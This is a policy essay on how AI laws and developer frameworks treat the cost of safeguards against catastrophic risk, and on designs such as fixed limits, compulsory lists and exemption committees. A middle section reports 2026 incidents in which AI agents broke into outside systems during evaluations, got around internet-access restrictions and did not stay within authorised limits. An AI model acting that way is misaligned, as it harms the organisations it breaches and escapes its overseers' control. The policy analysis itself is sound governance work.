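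New York nearly went further with the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts usually judge unreasonable risk as they do in negligence cases, so the duty would have balanced the cost of a precaution against the risk it reduced, without requiring a developer to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

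On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

### What developers promise, and what rivals can undo

These laws rely heavily on a developer's own framework, so the wording of the frameworks matters. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared eight developers and listed frameworks from five of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

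Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed earlier versions of the same five frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches and campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and they think artificial superintelligence would most likely lead to disaster. They found that the frameworks mostly listed dangerous abilities that would trigger extra safeguards. None stated how much risk the company would accept with safeguards in place, or described a way to estimate that risk.

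The three authors wanted developers to publish numerical risk estimates, as they say NASA does for the chance of catastrophic failure. They suspected that companies avoid this because honest figures would alarm investors and lawmakers. That is a guess about motives, although the absence of figures is easy to check. They thought a developer should stop when the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits, so even these worried critics weighed risk against benefit rather than asking for risk reduction at any cost.

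In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause" in training if one proved necessary. Collman and colleagues noticed that a later version of the policy omitted this commitment but kept the promise to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. A pause is more painful for a company that has not budgeted for it, so the omission made the remaining promise harder to keep.

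Anthropic also dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception depends on Anthropic's lead rather than on the cost of pausing. It would not apply if Anthropic were far ahead, even if waiting cost billions, but it would let the company continue with an equally dangerous model if it were level with a rival.

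OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written policies that let them take rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind says more loosely that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

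OpenAI's version is easier to hold a company to, because an outsider can check whether a rival has released an unprotected system and whether OpenAI has admitted to changing its rules. Nobody could easily tell when Google DeepMind's condition had been met.

### Marginal risk

These clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. Meta's framework is built around it. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan, so an ability that other tools already provide matters little.

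California uses a narrower comparison. SB 53 disregards information from a model if people can already find it in substantially similar form in a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for a large general-purpose model. A developer can therefore point to a library as the other source, but not to a competitor's model.

The EU Code relaxes two requirements based on how a model compares with others. A developer need not protect a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little. A developer can also skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no more than trivially higher on the relevant tests and must not create a materially different way for harm to occur.

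The developer must know the reference model well, which in practice will usually limit the developer to its own earlier models. This prevents most attempts to justify a new model's risks by comparing it with a rival's model. But any model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference, even if it never went through the assessment the Code now requires, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

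Marginal risk is a misleading measure when several companies use it at once. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a global pandemic with the help of any one of five similar models. If one developer adds a second filter, the group switches to another model and the risk stays at 1 in 1,000. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, even though the whole risk would disappear if all five removed the capability.

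This is a problem for both duties, because neither requires a safeguard that reduces no risk. The excuse doesn't depend on cost, so developers could still use it under a statute that only barred them from citing cost as a defense.

A legislature that measured each model's risk as though no competitor offered anything similar would sometimes require useless safeguards. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no filter, spending 300 million dollars a year on a second filter protects nobody, and the filter still blocks vaccine researchers' questions.

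The marginal-risk argument is also much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist needs only one model, so a second adds little risk. But a model that might escape its developer's control adds a new danger regardless of what other models exist. If two such models each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 in 1,000.

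| Instrument | What it requires | Cost the developer can plead |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems, from December 2027) | Reduce risk "in as far as technically feasible"; residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | None expressly; perhaps expense, through "reasonably" in paragraph 3 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (frontier models) | "Assess and mitigate" systemic risks | The text does not say |
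| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Proceed only if the developer finds the risks acceptable | None once it has set its limit, but it may consider cost in setting it |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Whatever the framework allows |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Whatever the framework allows |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Roadmaps and risk reports; no promise to pause without a significant lead | Ground lost to rivals |
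| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A rival's unprotected release, on stated conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 version | A safety case that the company finds adequate | Rivals' failure to adopt similar protocols |
| Meta, 2025 | Extra measures if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | None expressly, but risk that other tools already pose counts for little |

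### What developers gave up in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested some of these promises. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, until 28 August. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company would also revise its framework.

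A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed it to an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI stopped the affected run, paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

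Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The model had reportedly not stayed reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. After its own models breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

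The cost of any of this is hard to estimate. In the worked example, six months of delay costs 10 billion dollars, so at that rate two weeks would cost about 770 million. The true figure could be very different, since OpenAI kept selling its existing models and its engineers could work on other things. Giving up a release altogether presumably costs more than postponing one.

OpenAI also stopped while a competitor kept going. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, within days of the second pause. This counts against the claim that no developer can stop unless its rivals do, since OpenAI was able to, at least for a few weeks.

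The pauses are much weaker evidence of what developers would pay to remove a small chance of catastrophe. They came after agents had attacked or probed real organisations, when OpenAI and Anthropic also needed to reassure customers and avoid lawsuits. A model that exceeds its authority is a poor product as well as a danger, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons alone. A costly delay would be better evidence if the danger had hurt nobody and customers would never notice it.

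Each company also chose what would trigger a pause, how long it would last and when it could end. An outsider can't tell whether a developer resumed training because its safeguards were ready or because another week of delay seemed too expensive.

The public record also leaves out the occasions when a company found a problem and carried on. Suppose a developer meets ten problems that each justify a pause, and pauses only for the three that are cheapest to fix. Outsiders would see three pauses and might conclude that the developer always stops when it should. A regulator would need to see the company's internal decisions to detect the other seven problems. The reports required under the EU Code cover only some of those decisions, because a developer owes a report when it puts a model on the market, so models it shelves before then are left out.

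## Designs that combine the two duties

A legislature can let developers cite cost on some questions but not others. For example, it might ignore cost when deciding whether a model may exist but consider it when deciding how many tests the developer must run. Six designs divide these questions differently.

The worked example shows how the designs differ. The developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. The developer can tighten security (A), delay the release by six months (B), remove a dangerous capability (C) or not build the model (D). A, B and C together still leave a risk of 6.9 in 10,000.

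### A limit with weighing below it

Under a *fixed limit*, a developer may not proceed with a model whose risk exceeds a set level, whatever it costs to comply. Below that level, it must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. British regulators use this design, dividing risk into three regions. Koessler and colleagues discuss it for AI and would prefer regulators to set the limit. They find similar pairs of thresholds in American aerospace and international shipping. The cost of safeguards does not affect where the limit lies, but the benefits of the activity may. Some guidance tells regulators to disregard benefits above the limit, which Koessler and colleagues interpret as applying when regulators use the limit, not when they set it.

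If the limit is 1 in a million for each model, measures A, B and C leave the risk at 690 times the limit, so the developer may not build the model unless it finds better safeguards. A second model with a risk of 1 in 2 million would be under the limit, and with a disproportion factor of 10 its developer would have to adopt the security, delay and removal measures. By the same arithmetic, it would also have to abandon the model, because removing the whole risk is worth 40 billion dollars and abandoning the model costs only five times that. The limit would then have no purpose. A legislature that chose this design should therefore state that the limit alone determines whether a model may exist, and that ALARP governs only how the developer builds and releases it.

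A *two-step rule* looks similar to ALARP. An authority first decides what level of risk is safe without considering cost, then orders a further margin of safety and may consider cost in choosing it. The American court in the vinyl chloride case required this of EPA. The main difference is that the authority weighs cost against safety itself, whereas under ALARP the developer does so first and then defends its answer. EPA also had to base its first decision on health alone. If the same rule applied to AI, a model that might cure cancer would have to meet the same safe level of risk as one that writes advertisements.

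The authority would refuse the 1 in 1,000 model at the first step. For the 1 in 2 million model, it might order the security and the delay but decide that removing the capability costs too much. The developer could not reopen that decision by submitting its own calculation. But the authority would need to know enough about the model to make both decisions, and it would get most of its information from the developer.

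### Lists and multipliers

With a *compulsory list*, the developer must adopt every safeguard the regulator lists, regardless of cost or estimated risk, and may weigh cost only for other safeguards. HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical plants included a version of this rule, requiring controls to meet authoritative good practice "irrespective of situation based risk estimates". A plant operator could not leave out a standard control by calculating that an accident was unlikely.

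Tighter security and a minimum period of testing would suit such a list because inspectors can check both. Removing a capability is harder to list because the right one to remove differs from model to model. The developer would therefore weigh that measure and, at a risk of 1 in 1,000, would have to adopt it. But a regulator cannot require everyone to refrain from building, so the developer could adopt A, B and C and lawfully release a model with a 6.9 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. Whoever writes the list also has to know what works, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI controls are too new to have a record of use in real conditions.

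Under a *rising factor*, the developer may refuse a safeguard only if its cost exceeds its benefit by a factor that grows with the number of people who could die. HSE's chemical guidance uses a similar factor, which rises as the risk approaches the limit, though HSE admitted that it did not know how quickly. Inspectors could also raise the factor if there was a hospital or many children nearby, because patients and children are harder to evacuate.

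For large accidents, though, HSE moved away from this idea. Researchers had questioned giving deaths extra weight when they happen together, and HSE told its inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead. One objection is that a safeguard's benefit already includes every life it would save, so a factor that grows with the death toll counts the same lives twice. A defender of the extra weight could answer that extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths because it also prevents all later generations.

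A legislature might set the factor at 10 for accidents that kill up to 1,000 people and multiply it by 10 for each thousandfold increase in deaths. The factor for extinction would then be about 2,000. The developer in the worked example would owe all four measures, as it already did with a factor of 1. The higher factor changes what a developer owes only when the risk is smaller, and the developer can then cancel it by reporting a risk 2,000 times lower. Under HSE's version, reporting a risk low enough to count as broadly acceptable would reduce the factor itself to zero, provided the business follows good practice.

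### Sorting the costs

A legislature could instead decide which drawbacks of a safeguard count. The developer could refuse a safeguard because it would create new dangers or deprive the public of benefits, but not because it would lose the company money or customers. European medical device law makes a similar distinction. Koessler and colleagues also treat whether to weigh harms against benefits and whether to weigh the developer's expense as separate decisions, so a legislature can allow one without the other.

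At a risk of 1 in 1,000, this rule of *sorted costs* excuses the developer from very little. The developer must tighten its security, because doing so costs the public almost nothing. It may skip the delay only if waiting six months would cost the public more than 8 trillion dollars, and it may keep the capability only if removing it would cost the public more than 16 trillion. To justify building the model at all, it would have to show benefits of more than 80 trillion. At a risk of 1 in 2 million, it may skip the delay if waiting would cost the public 4 billion dollars. A model that speeds up the search for new medicines could easily be worth that much.

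Someone other than the developer should estimate those benefits, because the developer gains from a high figure. The estimate would still be rough. Shipping regulators used airline revenues to work out how much benefit justifies one expected death, but Koessler and colleagues note that revenue doesn't include benefits such as basic scientific discoveries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) accepts that the benefits of advanced AI may sometimes outweigh an increase in risk, but wants much better measurement before anyone relies on the comparison.

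### A ban with exemptions

The American Endangered Species Act of 1973 is the precedent for an *exemption committee*. A similar rule for AI would forbid developers to endanger humanity, whatever it costs to avoid doing so, unless a public body outside the industry grants an exemption.

The Endangered Species Act forbade federal agencies to take any action that would jeopardise an endangered species. In *TVA v Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter. The Court held that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost", and its ruling halted the dam (Mondaq, *Interior Department Convenes Rare Endangered Species 'God Squad' Committee Meeting*). Congress added an exemption process to the Act the same year.

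Under that process, a committee of senior officials can let a project proceed even if it may wipe out a species, hence its nickname, the "God Squad". Its six permanent members include the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army and the head of EPA, and each affected state also has a representative. According to Mondaq's *Invoking The "God Squad" In A National Energy Emergency*, an agency must first consult government biologists and look for a reasonable alternative. The committee then considers whether one exists, whether the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of the alternatives, and whether the project matters to the region or the nation. An exemption requires at least five votes, and the committee can attach conditions to protect the species.

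The committee refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, but Congress then passed a separate law exempting it, and the dam went ahead. A legislature can therefore override an outside body it created, even after that body has refused to let a project proceed.

If an AI law followed this design, the duty itself would prohibit the model with a 1 in 1,000 risk, and the developer would have to apply to the committee for permission. The committee could refuse, or it could allow the model on condition that the developer tightened its security, delayed the release and removed the capability. The developer would never have to judge whether its own model should exist. It could cite the 200 billion dollars at stake, but it would have to persuade people who did not stand to gain from that money.

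The committee met only three times in more than 45 years, which suggests that a strict ban with rare exemptions can work. However, the Act forbids only actions *likely* to jeopardise a species, and agencies can usually change a project enough to avoid doing so. A ban on any risk of human extinction would cover every frontier model, so an exemption committee would have to consider every release and would soon be working as a licensing office.

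The committee's fourth meeting exposed a more serious weakness in the Act, a separate route for national security that depends on a finding by the defense secretary. Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil And Gas Operations* reports that the committee first used this route on 31 March 2026, when it voted unanimously to exempt all oil and gas activity under the main federal offshore programme in the Gulf of Mexico. The Texas Observer's *How Trump's 'God Squad' Could Devastate Endangered Species Along Texas' Gulf Coast* says the decision took 17 minutes behind closed doors, whereas earlier deliberations had lasted days and produced narrow exemptions. All of the roughly 50 surviving Rice's whales live in the Gulf.

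Nilsen (2026), in *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's argument that disrupting oil production there "benefits our adversaries". An AI developer that wanted to skip a safeguard could make the same argument about Chinese competitors. A lawyer for Earthjustice, which campaigns for wildlife, told the Texas Observer that the Endangered Species Act had never stopped drilling in the Gulf, so the exemption would produce no more oil. Environmental advocates say it will only save companies the cost of protecting wildlife. If they are right, cost influenced a decision that was justified on security grounds.

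The exemption also made it harder to challenge the science in court. Farah (2026), in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, reported that in June a federal judge dismissed as moot a lawsuit over the government's analysis of the effects on wildlife. Some members of Congress want to reverse the exemption, and Wyner (2026), in *Don't let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species*, asks readers to support their bill. Congress can still restore the whales' protection if enough whales survive, but it could not correct a frontier AI exemption that led to human extinction.

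### How each design could fail

A law of this kind can fail if it turns into a ban, if regulators don't enforce it, if developers avoid it by estimating the risk as low, or if it weakens when rivals ignore it.

| Design | Becomes a ban | Goes unenforced | Gamed through the estimate | Weakens when rivals defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, ALARP below | If no developer can prove its model is under the limit | Likely if refusal would stop the whole industry | Very exposed: one low figure satisfies the limit and shrinks the ALARP duty | The limit holds, but rivals' risk remains |
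| Two-step rule | If the authority finds no safe level it can use | Likely if the authority can postpone the first step | Less exposed, if the authority makes its own estimate | The authority may order a thinner margin |
| Compulsory list | Unlikely | Unlikely, since inspectors can check each item | Safe for listed items, exposed for the rest | Holds until lobbyists shorten the list |
| Rising factor | Only if not building counts as a safeguard | Possible, since each case needs a calculation | Very exposed | Lost sales count as a cost unless the law excludes them |
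| Sorted costs | Unlikely, since lost benefits count | Possible, since benefits are hard to measure | Exposed twice, through risk and benefits | Excludes lost sales, but not the claim that a safeguard is useless |
| Exemption committee | If the committee is slow or very strict | Likely if exemptions become routine | Less exposed, since a low figure must persuade the committee | Very exposed through national security |

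Britain has already had trouble enforcing its version of the fixed limit. In its chemical guidance, HSE said its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based", meaning the chance of many deaths at once. It asked operators to take cheap measures voluntarily and wait for old plants to wear out. Extinction risk is mostly this kind of risk. A 1 in a million chance of extinction each year adds very little to any one person's risk of dying, but it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

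A legislature could combine the designs in the table. A compulsory list is the hardest for a developer to avoid by estimating the risk as low, but a developer that has adopted everything on the list can still go ahead with a dangerous model. A fixed limit on risk could prevent that, provided that someone reliable estimates the risk. Below the limit, the legislature could also replace ordinary ALARP with a rule on which costs count.

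Rivals pose a problem for every design, even if the law disregards lost sales. Koessler and colleagues warn against measuring a model's added risk against the risk that competitors' future models would create. If regulators allowed that, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. A statute that excludes competitive position must therefore specify which other models, if any, the regulator should consider when measuring how much a safeguard reduces risk.

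### Proposed limits

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI organisations promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advised on how to set these thresholds. Few people have proposed an actual probability as a threshold.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reasons in the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, they should accept a chance of extinction of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He adds that today's systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000. The heads of some AI companies have given much higher figures for catastrophic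 harm from AI, including 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google.

Russell starts with a limit 1,000 times stricter than the American one for nuclear reactors. American operators must show that the risk of reactor failure is below 1 in 10,000 a year, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. But Russell's next step is lenient, because he makes the limit only 10 to 100 times stricter for extinction, which would kill vastly more than 100 times as many people as a meltdown.

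Kent, writing about particle colliders, tightened the limit in proportion to the number of deaths and concluded that the yearly risk should be well below 1 in a million billion. Regulators who also think one large accident is worse than many small ones would tighten the limit faster. The Dutch nuclear rule, which Koessler and colleagues describe, makes the limit 100 times stricter for every tenfold increase in deaths. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the rule would set a limit of about 1 in 64 billion trillion a year. Its drafters had reactor accidents in mind, and nobody could show that any human activity met such a standard.

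A much looser figure comes from the first atomic test. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) repeats a story, which it calls apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000, which led Compton to support the test. At today's population, a 3 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 240,000 expected deaths. The paper proposes calling the probability of losing control of superintelligent AI the "Compton constant", but it sets no limit on that probability.

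| Source | Highest acceptable risk | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, in the story about the 1945 test | 3 in 100,000, for one test | The estimate that reportedly satisfied him |
| Cost-benefit arithmetic in the worked example | 1 in 400,000, for one model | Removing the risk is worth the $200 billion cost of not building |
| Russell's interview | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Ten to 100 times stricter than for a meltdown |
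| Kent, on colliders | Well below 1 in a million billion a year | Scaled up from limits on nuclear waste |

The loosest and strictest figures in the table differ by a factor of at least 30 billion. Copying another industry's limit would not resolve the disagreement, because those limits vary widely too. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report accepted probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Rules that limit the risk to each individual would be far too lenient. British nuclear policy treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, so applying it to AI would mean accepting an extinction risk just under that level.

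*Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a collection of limits from many industries, describes an American goal for nuclear plants that has a similar problem. The goal requires a plant to add less than 0.1 percent to the background risk that people already run. This limit may be sensible for a local hazard, but it does not distinguish between a few more scattered deaths and the death of everyone together.

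A limit must also specify whether it applies to each source of risk or to their total. If each model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction and developers release ten a year, the chance of extinction over 20 years is about 18 percent. American rocket regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. A legislature that wanted to keep the yearly risk from all AI below 1 in 100 million could allow each of 20 releases in a year a risk of only 1 in 2 billion.

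### Why a number moves the argument to the estimate

Once a legislature has chosen a limit, the developer only has to show that its model's risk is below it. But AI experts disagree far more about the technology's risk than they could about any plausible limit. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

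Risk estimates also depend on who makes them. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard, whose median answer before the event was about 50 percent. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, so its answer is not representative. But a regulator could also end up with a panel whose members all lean one way.

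An assessor who believes the 5 percent figure applies to a new model will find that the model breaches every limit in the table, while one who agrees with LeCun will probably find that it breaches none. A change of assessor could therefore reverse the verdict, even though tightening the limit from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion would rarely change it.

A stated limit still has some value. Koessler and colleagues argue that it stops a company from deciding, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 3 percent for defining its risk tolerance, and noted that the company will act on some tolerance whether or not it publishes one. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that without a level of risk accepted by society, developers have been able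 to set thresholds that outsiders cannot verify.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues against waiting for better estimates, because decision-makers have to use rough, disputed probabilities when doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials. The argument is fair, but those engineers had damaged seals from earlier flights to examine, and nobody has comparable evidence about human extinction.

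The people who set the limit also need authority to do so. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that acceptable failure rates for AI should be decided publicly rather than by engineers or by developers certifying themselves, and says that no major jurisdiction has made this decision. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels for each type of consequence.

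### What could replace a number

A regulator could replace the probability with something testers can observe. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes two tests in sequence. The first is whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the second is whether the safeguards make the model safe enough to release or train further.

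Koessler and colleagues would derive the capability threshold from a limit on risk. The regulator might estimate that ten groups a year will try to make a pathogen that could kill nearly everyone, and that one success in 1,000 would lead to extinction. To keep the yearly risk of extinction at or below 1 in a million, it could not allow a model that gives each group more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Researchers could then study how far novices get with a model's help on harmless versions of the laboratory work, and translate that level of help into a test for new models.

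The regulator would still have to guess the number of groups and the chance of extinction, but it would do so once, in public, before any particular model was ready. Developers and critics could then argue about a test that others can repeat. But Ziosi and colleagues report that results can change with small differences in how testers phrase their requests, and that tests may not reveal everything a model can do. The approach is also weaker for loss of control, because nobody can list the abilities a model would need for it as confidently as the steps in making a pathogen.

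An outside assessor could also make the estimate less dependent on the developer. Koessler and colleagues note that the developer knows what its model can do, while the government knows more about terrorists and their plans, so neither can make a good estimate alone. They suggest dividing a biological attack into five steps, from having the idea to releasing the pathogen, and asking different people to estimate each one. No single assessor could then easily steer the result. But if all five favoured the developer and halved their estimates, the final risk estimate would be 32 times too low. The regulator should therefore choose and pay the assessors.

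The third option is to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. Behrens and Özcan find that in nuclear power and food, governments set the standard and businesses must prove they meet it. *Taking control* (2023) proposes the same for the most powerful AI, so that developers must provide affirmative evidence that its risks are below an acceptable level. If one expert puts the risk at 99 percent and another at zero, the developer would have to resolve the disagreement before proceeding.

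If the developer bears the burden of proof, it gains less from a low risk estimate, because an unsupported figure no longer counts. But this rule could again amount to a ban, because no developer can prove today that its model's risk is below 1 in a billion, and a regulator who insisted on such proof would refuse every model. The law would have to describe evidence that a careful developer could produce, such as passing specified tests with a safety margin, and the regulator would have to refuse models that lacked it.

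### One regulator or many

A single regulator can enforce a compulsory list of safeguards, because it can inspect developers in its own country and refuse entry to foreign models that lack them. Honda, for example, had to meet American emissions limits to sell cars in the United States. The same regulator could also apply a rising factor or count only some kinds of cost. These rules make each model safer, although a developer that does not need the country's customers could ignore them.

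A fixed limit or a two-step rule can also work in one country if it applies to each model separately, but it cannot control the total risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that society bears the combined risk from all companies, while most discussion concerns one company at a time. If a country kept the risk from its own developers below 1 in a million a year and a foreign developer created a risk of 1 in 10,000, people in both countries would face a risk more than 100 times the limit. Controlling the total risk would require the main AI-producing states to agree on a limit, divide it among themselves and check one another's estimates.

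*Taking control* proposes an international body for this purpose, called MAGIC. It would set the acceptable risk and sort AI projects by the amount of computation used in training. The smallest projects would continue as usual, developers would have to prove that larger ones were safe, and only MAGIC could run those above a "moratorium threshold". The paper proposes an initial threshold of 10^24 operations, a tenth of the amount at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Inspectors from different countries could agree on an amount of computation much more easily than on a probability of extinction. However, Koessler and colleagues consider computation a very imperfect guide to risk and would use it only to select models for closer examination.

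An exemption committee is the design that most needs agreement among countries, because its members would be accepting a risk on behalf of people in other countries. The American committee gives a seat to each U.S. state that a project affects, and by that rule every country would have a claim to a seat when a model could cause human extinction.
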